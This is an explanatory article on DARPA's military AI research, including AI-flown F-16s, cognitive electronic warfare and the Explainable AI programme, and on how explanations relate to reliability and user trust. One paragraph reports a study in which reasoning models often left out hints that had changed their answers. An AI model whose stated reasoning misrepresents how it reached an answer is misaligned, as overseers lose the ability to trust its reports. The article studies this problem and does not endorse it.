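# DARPA's research on autonomous weapons, explainable AI and machine-learning electronic warfare

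## What DARPA does, and what counts as reliable military AI

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The US government created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent a rival's technology from surprising the country again. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027.

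Part of that money goes to artificial intelligence for combat. DARPA has paid for software that flies fighter jets, for research on radio equipment that could work out in mid-flight how to jam an unfamiliar radar, and for ways of showing users why a model gave a particular answer. A commander who sends such a system into combat needs some reason to think it will work there, which could be anything from a single impressive flight to a mathematical proof. DARPA has also paid researchers to find out whether an explanation from the system gives the commander any further reason to rely on it.

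### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays outside organizations, which it calls performers, to do its research. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of the work, universities 18%, and federal laboratories and similar bodies 11%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress.

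The programme manager decides what the performers work on. Managers come from universities, industry and government for a limited term, generally three to five years, and DARPA estimates that a quarter of them leave each year. DARPA's *Program Managers* describes them as the people who conceive a programme, set its milestones and oversee the research. They can choose whether to ask outside experts to review proposals, but the agency's leaders must agree before a project receives support or ends. Every programme begins with the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions used to decide whether the risk is worth taking, according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*.

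DARPA then publishes a call for proposals, often named a "broad agency announcement". DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), issued in August 2016, was the call for its best-known programme on explanations. More recently, DARPA published the solicitation for CLARA, a programme that joins machine learning to logical reasoning, on 10 February 2026. An amendment from DARPA (2026) moved the deadline to 17 April and the planned start to 22 June, a little over four months after the solicitation. Several teams usually work on the same problem at the same time. For example, Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that DARPA expected to award multiple contracts for AIR, its current programme on AI for air combat.

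The contracts run in phases, each with goals that the manager sets in advance. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes the full scheme for that programme to prospective teams. Phase 1 lasts fifteen months and phase 2 nine. In phase 1 a team must combine at least two kinds of AI, one that learns and one that reasons by logical rules; in phase 2 it must combine at least three. In both phases, the error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing method. A separate group checks the results and chooses the scenarios on which teams try their tools at two "hackathons". Whether a DARPA project keeps its funding depends on its progress towards such milestones, and a manager who thinks an idea is failing can move the money elsewhere.

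The last step is transition, when a result passes to a military service or into a product, and DARPA's role largely ends there. The Pentagon sorts its research spending by budget code, starting with 6.1 for basic research. DARPA's research funding stops at 6.3, advanced technology development, so others must pay for component prototypes (6.4) and the development of complete systems (6.5). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined transition in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). It found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and defined it too inconsistently for GAO to assess the record of the 150 programmes DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO studied ten of them closely and found that demand for the technology and a long-standing DARPA interest in the field mattered most to success.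 Close work with the future user and clear technical goals also helped. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training for managers and wider release of technical data, but later closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

### Why first demonstrations come easily and failure rates do not

This way of working is good for finding out whether something can be done at all. The Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which DARPA (2023) dates to 2019, is an example. Within about a year, an AI agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, though the programme manager, Dan Javorsek, cautioned that it had done so "in this limited environment" (DARPA, 2020). DARPA's *ACE* dates the first dogfights in the air between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-piloted one to 2023, and lists more in 2024.

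Showing that a failure rate is low takes many flights. Suppose the Air Force wanted to be 95% confident that an AI pilot fails on fewer than one sortie in 1,000. If *p* is the chance of failure on each sortie, the chance of flying *n* independent sorties without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.001, that chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So the Air Force would need about 3,000 sorties in a row without a failure, all with the same software and under the conditions it cares about. Strictly speaking, each retraining of the agent restarts the count.

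Few research programmes could pay for that, and DARPA's have little reason to try. Their milestones mostly test whether a new method beats the old one, and a method can do that while still failing often. Their funding ends just before the stage at which a military service would build the system and use it daily. Programme managers also move on. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and in the same notice that James Valpiani, the manager of AIR, would leave that month and Patrick Highland would succeed him.

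Successive programmes provide some continuity. AIR took over aircraft and methods from ACE, and its deputy manager, Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory, stayed on through the change. Test data can build up across programmes in this way, but nobody has to compile them into a reliability record. The Congressional Research Service also cites critics who complain that rapid turnover makes the agency lose institutional memory.

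### The terms, with examples

*Autonomy* is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Aerospace America reported that on the first AIR flight, in July 2026, a test pilot took off in an F-16, let the AI software fly the aircraft autonomously, then took back control to land.

Once activated, an *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, the usual example, is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it. A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only targets that an operator has chosen. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers itself toward an aircraft that a pilot has picked. The Pentagon makes this distinction in Directive 3000.09, which also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons.

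With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve each action, as when an operator must press a button before every shot. A *human on the loop* watches the system and can step in. The pilots in the AIR cockpits are on the loop, since they monitor the software and can take back control with a switch. Official usage is inconsistent, though. DARPA's 2026 announcement describes the F-16 tests as human-on-the-loop, while the earlier notice reported by Inside Defense used "human-in-the-loop" for the F-16s. It therefore helps to check what the person can actually do, and how fast, when either phrase appears.

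A *neural network* is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune by running it on examples until its outputs are right. Given enough labelled photographs of handwritten digits, a network learns to tell a 3 from an 8 without anyone writing a rule for the difference. *Reinforcement learning* tunes an agent by trial and error. For example, the agent might fly thousands of simulated dogfights and earn points for staying behind its opponent. What it learns depends on how the designers award points, and their scoring may not match what a squadron wants.

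*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A network trained only on images of tanks in the desert may miss tanks in snow. War constantly produces such differences, some by accident and some through deliberate enemy action.

*Electronic warfare* is the use of the radio spectrum to sense, deceive or disrupt an opponent and to protect one's own systems. For example, a jet might jam a missile battery's radar with noise. DARPA describes the usual method as identifying the hostile radar, then applying a preprogrammed countermeasure. This works badly against a radar whose operators can change its signals in software, because the new signal may not match any on file. In *cognitive electronic warfare*, the system learns about the unfamiliar signal during the mission and adapts its response.

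### Four things that go by the name of trust

DARPA's documents use the word "trust" in different senses. DARPA's *ACE* includes methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in the program's purpose, which makes trust the pilot's attitude. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes users who "appropriately trust" their machines, so too much trust counts as a fault. In July 2026, Valpiani referred to "trusted, autonomous air combat capabilities", where trust sounds like a property of the aircraft. In all, the word covers four separate things.

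*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what it should under stated conditions. *Robustness* is how well its performance holds when conditions change or an opponent interferes. *Assurance* is evidence, from tests or proofs, that justifies confidence before anyone uses the system. *User confidence* is how much the operator trusts the system, rightly or wrongly. The goal is calibrated reliance, where the operator accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

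Reliability, robustness and operator confidence can move in different directions. In an invented example, a drone's neural network picks out enemy air-defence trucks in camera images and shows them to an operator. It gets 90% of images right in desert tests and 80% in snow. After its engineers retrain it on many more desert pictures, its score rises to 97% in the desert but drops to 60% in snow. The network is now more reliable in the desert but less robust, and operators who have flown only in the desert will have more confidence in it.

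The engineers could instead have trained the system on snow, smoke and camouflage, and ended up with a score of 88 in both places. That would have made it more robust but slightly less reliable in the desert.

The team then adds a simple rule-checker and proves that, whatever the network outputs, no truck whose estimated position lies inside a protected zone can reach the operator's list. This increases assurance, but because the position estimates carry some error, the checker also discards real targets just outside the zone, and the drone does its job less often. If the team later swaps in a bigger network that no verification tool can handle, scores may improve while the team has less evidence about the network itself. One bad mistake in front of a general can also ruin confidence in the system, even if its error rate has just halved.

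An explanation could affect any of the four. For example, the drone's display might highlight the part of each image that weighed most in the network's answer. If engineers see it highlight the sand instead of the truck, they have found a fault, and repairing it may improve reliability. An operator who merely finds the picture convincing will accept more answers, including more wrong ones, even though the network has not improved. A rise in reported trust alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method works.

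The official definitions do not always keep these things apart. Grosof defines assurance for CLARA as "verifiability with strong explainability", which makes explanation part of assurance. Reliability is scored separately under the same heading, by comparing the correctness of a system's decisions, including in edge cases, with that of a conventionally engineered system. Teams are to measure correctness by the area under the ROC curve or a similar metric. The area under the curve is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is useful for comparing methods, but a commander cannot use it to determine how often the system will be wrong at the setting he actually uses. He would still need a count of errors under stated conditions.

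Robustness is similarly split between handling natural distribution shift and resisting deliberate attacks. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have studied natural shift extensively but have tested deliberate attacks on AI mostly in settings far more controlled than a battlefield. A network that works in snow may still misread a scene containing a sticker that an enemy has designed to fool it.

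### The main programmes

DARPA began its work on cognitive electronic warfare in 2010 with BLADE, which dealt with wireless communications. DARPA's *BLADE* lists the programme as complete. In July 2012, DARPA called for proposals for ARC, a companion effort against radars, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). A notice from the contractor, BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016), valued a later extension at $13.3 million.

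The newer programmes show where DARPA thinks the gaps are. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier research had avoided, including real sensors, larger battles and deception by the enemy. One contract under that programme runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job* (2025). DARPA's *CLARA* starts from the view that industry gets only weak assurance by adding pieces of logical reasoning to a learned model.

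| Programme | Years | Goal | Status in late 2026, or a dated milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare) | From 2010 | Detect new radio threats in the field, devise countermeasures and judge their effect from the threat's signals | Complete |
| ARC (Adaptive Radar Countermeasures) | From 2012 | Generate countermeasures in real time against new, unknown and adaptive radars | DARPA extended BAE Systems' contract in November 2016 |
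| XAI (Explainable Artificial Intelligence) | 2017–2021 | Build accurate models that users can understand, appropriately trust and manage | Complete |
| ACE (Air Combat Evolution) | From 2019 | Increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy, with dogfighting as the test problem | Dogfights in the air in 2023 and 2024; AIR builds on the results |
| AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) | Four-year plan; one contract runs through 2028 | Develop AI for several aircraft fighting beyond visual range | Test flights on modified F-16s under way in July 2026 |
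| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | DARPA gives no dates | Build a red team, a group that attacks systems on their owner's behalf, for military AI on the ground and in the air | No completion notice from DARPA |
| CLARA (Compositional Learning-and-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | Two years, on the plan of 2026 | Combine machine learning with logical reasoning so that software can check the outputs by proof | Planned start 22 June 2026 |

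Over the same years DARPA also funded drone swarms, off-road vehicles and ships without crews. These efforts have produced very different kinds of evidence. Experiments with users can measure confidence and calibrated reliance, but not how reliable the machine is. Simulated contests can be repeated thousands of times to yield a failure rate, but that rate holds only for the simulator. Flight and field trials add real weather and real sensors, but there are usually too few to reveal a rare fault. Radio tests show how equipment responds to the signals that the testers thought to send. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one may only mean that the attackers missed it. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions but no others. The record of fielded systems comes closest to what a commander wants to know, provided that someone noticed and recorded the failures.

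## How the Explainable AI programme built explanations

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) began in May 2017 and ran for four years. In its August 2016 call for proposals, DARPA justified the programme by comparing early AI with machine learning. Early AI programs applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, so the programs could print the steps behind an answer. But they were expensive to build and failed in complicated real situations. Machine learning gave much better results, but a trained neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that mean nothing to the person relying on it.

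The call describes two people with this problem. One is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from a huge collection of video and other data. Some recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst must also notice when the software gets worse because the world has changed. The other is a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions, perhaps including some its designers never considered. DARPA argued that neither could manage the system well without seeing the reasons for its decisions. At a briefing for prospective applicants the next day, DARPA listed six questions that users need to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

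The reasons for a neural network's outputs are hard to see. Finding out whether operators do a better job when they can see some of those reasons requires studying the operators. David Gunning, who launched the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation, wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that only psychological experiments with users could measure how well an explanation works.

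DARPA also assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle has tracks and whether it has a gun. Anyone can follow the chain, but DARPA expected trees to be less accurate than deep neural networks, whose many layers of calculation nobody can follow. DARPA drew a chart with deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. It marked the explainability axis "notional", so the positions are judgements rather than measurements.

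### Three strategies and eleven teams

DARPA suggested three ways around the trade-off. *Interpretable models* are simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to put the decisions into words. In an example on a November 2017 DARPA slide, software identifies a downy woodpecker and describes the bird as black and white with a red spot on its crown. *Model induction* works without examining the inside of the trained model. Software feeds the model many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way.

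Each of the eleven development teams had to build a model and a display to explain it. DARPA expected to pay each team $800,000 to $2 million a year, which comes to between $35 million and $88 million for eleven teams over four years. A separate team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) studied the psychology of explanation and worked out what to measure. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

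| Team leader | Problem area | Main approach, as Gunning and Aha describe it |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Extra networks that describe a model's decisions, and networks built from modules with known jobs |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model to learn what causes its decisions |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs that break a scene or task into parts, causes and goals |
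| Oregon State | Autonomous systems | Agents that mix ordinary program code with learned decisions |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomous systems | A model of human thinking linked to a simulated drone's learned skills |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomous systems | Descriptions of an agent's behaviour, and the training data that most influenced it |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Highlighted image regions and retrieved evidence |
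| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Names for individual neurons, heat maps and similar past cases |
| UT Dallas | Data analysis | Models of probability and logic that users can correct |
| Texas A&M | Data analysis | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Data analysis | Examples chosen to teach the user what the model inferred |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which pixels most affected the model's answer. Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.93 for "truck". One method calculates how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Another covers patches of the image one at a time. If the score falls to 0.40 when the wheels are covered but only to 0.92 when the sky is covered, the map highlights the wheels.

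Raytheon BBN's team used a version called Grad-CAM, which does a similar calculation on a layer inside the network. The team combined the resulting maps with names for individual neurons, so that the system could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

A heat map alone leaves out that last part. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, illustrated this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) with two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps looked nearly the same, but a user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

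Saliency maps are even less informative about an agent that acts over time. A drone might turn now because of where it needs to be in a minute, and that place isn't in the image. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) criticises saliency maps for not accounting for what the agent will do next.

### Reward decomposition

An agent trained by reinforcement learning normally keeps one number for each action it could take. That number, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total future reward it expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as trained. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) credits Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) with the idea of splitting the number up to explain a choice. The designers name the parts of the reward before training, and the agent learns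 a separate value for each part *c*. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets it out, the parts add up to the whole:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*)

Take an invented agent that must choose between attacking and holding its position.

| Part of the reward | Attack | Hold | Attack minus hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| Own losses | −5 | 0 | −5 |
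| Total | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The totals show only that the agent slightly prefers to attack. Its commander would also want to know that attacking adds six points of damage and five points of losses. The choice also depends on how heavily the designers weighted losses. If the commander multiplies that weight by *w*, attacking is worth 8 − 5*w* and holding is still worth 2, so the two are equal when *w* is 1.2. A commander who gives losses of his own aircraft over 20% more weight than the designers did should hold. An agent retrained with the new weight might also fight differently later on, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

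The right-hand column is called a reward difference explanation. With ten parts instead of two it would be hard to read, so a shorter version lists just enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the +6 for damage is enough. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an agent by the reward it expects, and many of them split the reward into parts like this.

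Unlike a heat map, the split shows the actual numbers that the agent added up to make its choice, but it doesn't show whether they are right. If the agent has underestimated its losses by two points, the table won't reveal the error, and nobody can see how the network produced the −5. According to the 2022 survey, users also need further explanation before they can act on such a chart.

### Counterfactuals from a causal model

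A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to act differently. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, built these with two universities. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, explain why it isn't enough to alter the model's input and see what happens. If a vision system misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation might be that it would have detected him if he had worn brighter clothes. But the input is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel represents clothing.

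So the team built a causal model of the first model. The team changed one thing at a time in the agent's world, such as the number of enemies, held everything else constant and recorded what the agent did. It then fitted the causal model to the results of many such trials. The model's inputs are things a player would recognize, and its outputs are the agent's actions. Software could then search the causal model for changes that would have led to a different action. In a small battle built in the strategy game StarCraft II, the display showed a player that the agent had attacked a certain square because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of its own marines.

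There are usually too many counterfactuals to show, because one large change or several small ones together may alter the system's action. Druce and colleagues illustrate the problem of choosing among them with an old puzzle about flowers that died. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them by watering them, but only the gardener's failure to do so sounds like an explanation. Nobody has a general method for programming a system to make that judgement.

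The team made its most useful discovery when its explanations failed. Its agent played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanation software could not produce a sensible reason for anything the agent did. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and each time the score collapsed. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met and had not learned a general rule.

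Ordinary scores had not revealed a serious lack of robustness. The researchers could have found it by testing on altered boards, without explanation software, but they didn't think to run those tests until the explanations made no sense. Later they compared learning methods on CoinRun, a game with many versions of its levels. After training on 10,000 versions, an agent using one common method coped with 90% of new ones, and an agent using the Amidar agent's method coped with 80%.

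### Showing the agent's search tree

Some agents plan ahead like a chess program, and a display can show their plans. Lam, Lin and colleagues tried this at Oregon State in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021). They used Tug of War, a game they built with the StarCraft II engine. Two players buy soldiers for one of two lanes before each 30-second wave, and the soldiers march to attack the other side's bases.

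The agent first picks the 20 purchases that look best. For each one, it considers ten replies by the opponent and predicts the state of the game one wave later. From each of those states it tries five more purchases against three replies each, which gives up to 3,000 predicted futures. It estimates its chance of winning in every one, then makes the purchase that gives it the best chance if the opponent always plays its strongest reply.

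The display first shows the line of play that the agent expects, and the user can open others beside it. In one position, the agent's first choice had an estimated 88.8% chance of winning and its fourth choice 84.0%. Anyone who knows the rules can check a single prediction, although no one could check all 3,000 futures.

Five people who had built the system spent about four hours looking for faults in 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the number of marines in the bottom lane depended on what the players had bought for the top lane. A third showed enemy soldiers of a type the enemy had no building to produce. The researchers suggested more training on positions where the agent's own bases were nearly destroyed, because a winning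 agent rarely encountered them.

These are specific faults that an engineer can repair, and most explanations are less useful than that. But the system's developers did the testing, and no second group searched for faults without the display. We therefore can't tell from the study how many faults the developers missed, or whether a pilot would have found any.

### Explanation by chosen examples

Rutgers University's technique, Bayesian teaching, explains an answer by showing the user a few well-chosen cases. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Turek, a later manager of the programme, shows the technique applied to medical images. The model classifies whether a patient has a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the display shows the patient's image beside examples of what the model has and has not learned to classify as a pneumothorax.

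To choose the examples, the software uses a model of how a person learns. If *θ* is the network's answer and *D* is a possible set of examples, then, when no set has a head start,

*P*(choose *D*) ∝ *P*(learner concludes *θ* after seeing *D*)

Suppose there are only two sets to choose from. The simulated learner reaches the network's answer 90% of the time with one set and 60% of the time with the other. The software can either choose the better set with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), which is 60%, or choose it every time.

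Good examples can teach a user a lot without technical language, but the method depends on how closely the simulated learner matches a real one. It also teaches users to predict the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Turek reports that radiologists in a user study were better at predicting the algorithm's output than the patient's condition. Predicting the output helps a radiologist spot when the algorithm will be wrong only if the radiologist has another way to diagnose the patient.

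### What DARPA planned and later dropped

Under the 2016 call, each team would work on problems of its own choosing for the first 18 months, and then all the teams would compete for 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator. DARPA's slides from November 2017 still showed this plan. By 2019, Gunning and Aha had renamed the second phase from "comparative evaluations" to "government evaluations", and the developers would help select the problems.

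DARPA probably made the contest hard to run by funding such different work, because no obvious test suits both a system that answers questions about films and an agent that flies a simulated drone. Without the contest, however, nobody could compare the techniques directly. If one team's users improved by 10% and another's by 5%, the difference could come from the task, the users or the explanations.

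DARPA also wanted the psychology team to write a computational model of explanation, software that would predict how well a given explanation would work on people. The call set delivery for month 24, followed by yearly checks against the teams' results. The 2019 schedule instead listed a "theoretical" model. Gunning and Aha print it as a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects performance and eventually trust. Developers can use it to decide what to measure at each step, but it doesn't predict the measurements, so they still have to recruit people to test any new kind of explanation.

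Kitware, a company on the Berkeley team, collected code and other results from the programme in a free toolkit, which Hu and colleagues (2021) describe in *XAITK*. The toolkit includes a library for making saliency maps.

### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

Some of the programme's results count against the trade-off it started from. Turek describes Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique for telling very similar things apart. It compares the parts of an image that led to the network's first answer with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects the answer if they don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

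Guided Zoom uses an explanation to check an answer rather than training a network to explain itself. In the programme's retrospective, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek (2021) reported that training networks to explain themselves sometimes also improved their accuracy. Explanations probably help by giving the network extra guidance about which features matter.

Rudin rejects the trade-off more generally, and her 2019 article reprints DARPA's chart as a fictional example of it. She argues that for tables of data with meaningful columns, a simple model usually does about as well as a complicated one, provided someone makes the effort to find it. In her example, a few rules about age, sex and past crimes predicted re-arrest roughly as well as a secret commercial tool used by American courts. If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, there is no reason to build the opaque one and then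 try to explain it.

The usual reply to Rudin is that images, video and radar returns don't come in meaningful columns, and deep networks do best on such data. But her group has built image networks that classify a bird by comparing its parts with typical examples, so the question is open even there. DARPA had funded some work on the kind of model she favours, since interpretable models were one of the programme's three strategies, and CLARA later returned to readable logical rules. Rudin's advice to try the simple model first is sound for a planner working from a table of fuel, range and ammunition.

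### Is the explanation true?

An explanation can be clear and popular with users and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computed. A search tree is a highly faithful explanation because the agent chose its move from that tree. A causal model or a mimic is only a stand-in for the original, and *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that its explanations necessarily differ from how the system works. Rudin notes that if a stand-in agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

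DARPA's call for proposals suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Its framework for judging explanations covered user satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, task performance, trust and the ability to correct mistakes. It included no direct check of whether an explanation matched the model's computation. The test of mental models would catch some false explanations, because a user who believes one should be bad at predicting what the system will do next, but it would probably miss a false explanation that led to correct predictions on the test questions.

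*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained, and then redrew the maps. A faithful map should change completely, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed, so they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, so the test does not rule out saliency maps in general, though a method that passes may still mislead in other ways.

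The same problem occurs in language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better, but fluent reasoning is not enough to show how a model reached its answer.

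*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), by the programme's psychologists at IHMC and elsewhere, describes many of the explanations the field had produced as just clues or hints about the model. Such hints can still be useful to an engineer who tests them.

### The case for testing instead

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that we should demand explanations at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. Many treatments with convincing theories behind them have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London would rather have a system that has proved accurate in careful trials than one with an appealing explanation and a weaker record.

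In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that an opaque model with a tool to highlight the important features could, in principle, offer the same kind of support for its conclusions as a human expert. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease might point to the plaques on a scan, mention her training and add that all her previous readings were highly accurate. Most of us would accept that, though she can't describe what her brain did.

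London's argument is strong where the trials exist. A drug company can test thousands of patients, and it faces no opponent who studies the drug and changes tactics. The makers of an AI pilot could seldom afford the thousands of sorties they would need, and an enemy could make the results out of date in a week. When testing is this scarce, examining even some of the system's reasons may expose a fault, as it did with the Amidar agent, before combat does. But it can't establish the failure rate, and finding no bad reasons in a few hours is weak evidence that there are none.

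The otherwise sceptical post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) considers a practical defence of explanations, which is that an explanation has some value if it helps people make better decisions, even if it is meaningless as an account of the model. The post calls this shaky ground for a research field. The defence is weaker still for a weapon, because an explanation that helped operators in the test may mislead them once conditions change.

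## Experiments on whether explanations help users

Suppose an AI names the type of vehicle in each of 1,000 images, and an analyst either accepts each answer or works out his own. An explanation affects their combined results mainly by changing which answers he accepts. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, and *h* the probability that the analyst is right when he works alone. He accepts the AI's right answers with probability *a* and its wrong ones with probability *b*. The pair can get an image right in three ways: he accepts a right answer, he rejects a right answer but reaches it himself, or he rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one. Adding up the probabilities gives

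Team accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

which is the same as

Team accuracy = *p* − *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

In this form, the team's accuracy is the AI's own accuracy, minus *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) for the cases where the analyst overrules a right answer and gets the image wrong, plus (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h* for the cases where he corrects a mistake. The table gives the results for an AI that is right 90% of the time and an analyst who is right 75% of the time.

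| What the analyst does | *a* | *b* | Loss | Gain | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Rejects mainly wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.934 |
| Rejects one answer in five, right or wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.870 |

To do better than the AI alone, this analyst has to reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. In general, (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) must be greater than *p*(1 − *h*)/((1 − *p*)*h*). If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, he has to reject wrong answers more than 33 times as often as right ones, which is much harder.

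An explanation might also just make the analyst more trusting. If *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, team accuracy changes by *d*(*p* − *h*). That helps an analyst who was wrongly ignoring a good AI, and raises team accuracy in the bottom row from 0.870 back to 0.900. But an order to accept every answer would do the same, and the team could never be more accurate than the AI. To beat the AI's accuracy, the explanation has to help the analyst tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what calibrated reliance means.

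The formula assumes that *h* is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. This overstates the analyst's accuracy on images the AI gets wrong, because some images, such as a truck under camouflage netting, are hard for both of them. Suppose that, working alone, he gets right only half of the images the AI gets wrong and 78% of the others. He still scores about 75% overall, but the team's score in the middle row drops from 0.934 to 0.920. The formula also counts every error equally, although some errors would matter more to a commander than others.

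### What the researchers measured

About 12,700 people took part in user studies during the Explainable AI programme. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked on their own, many on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks.

For the programme's final year, Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to grade the design of these studies. The team checked whether the task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis were sound. A high score meant that a study could answer its question, whether or not the explanations had worked.

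Researchers often measure something easier than *a* and *b*. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations, and only about a fifth measured how well people and AI performed together. More measured trust, or whether users understood the model. Testing understanding is reasonable, since a user who knows how a system works may be able to tell when it will fail, but whether users can do so needs separate evidence.

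### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the understanding of 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Ninety-seven participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built a small game, later called 4-Towers, in which an AI agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision, the agent must attack something in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or to friendly units. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got bars that split the agent's expected reward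 into parts, and one got both.

Afterwards, everyone wrote a description of how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions on four basic facts, such as the agent's goal of maximizing its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. People who had seen both maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. If explanations made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about once in 200 experiments. Neither maps nor bars alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

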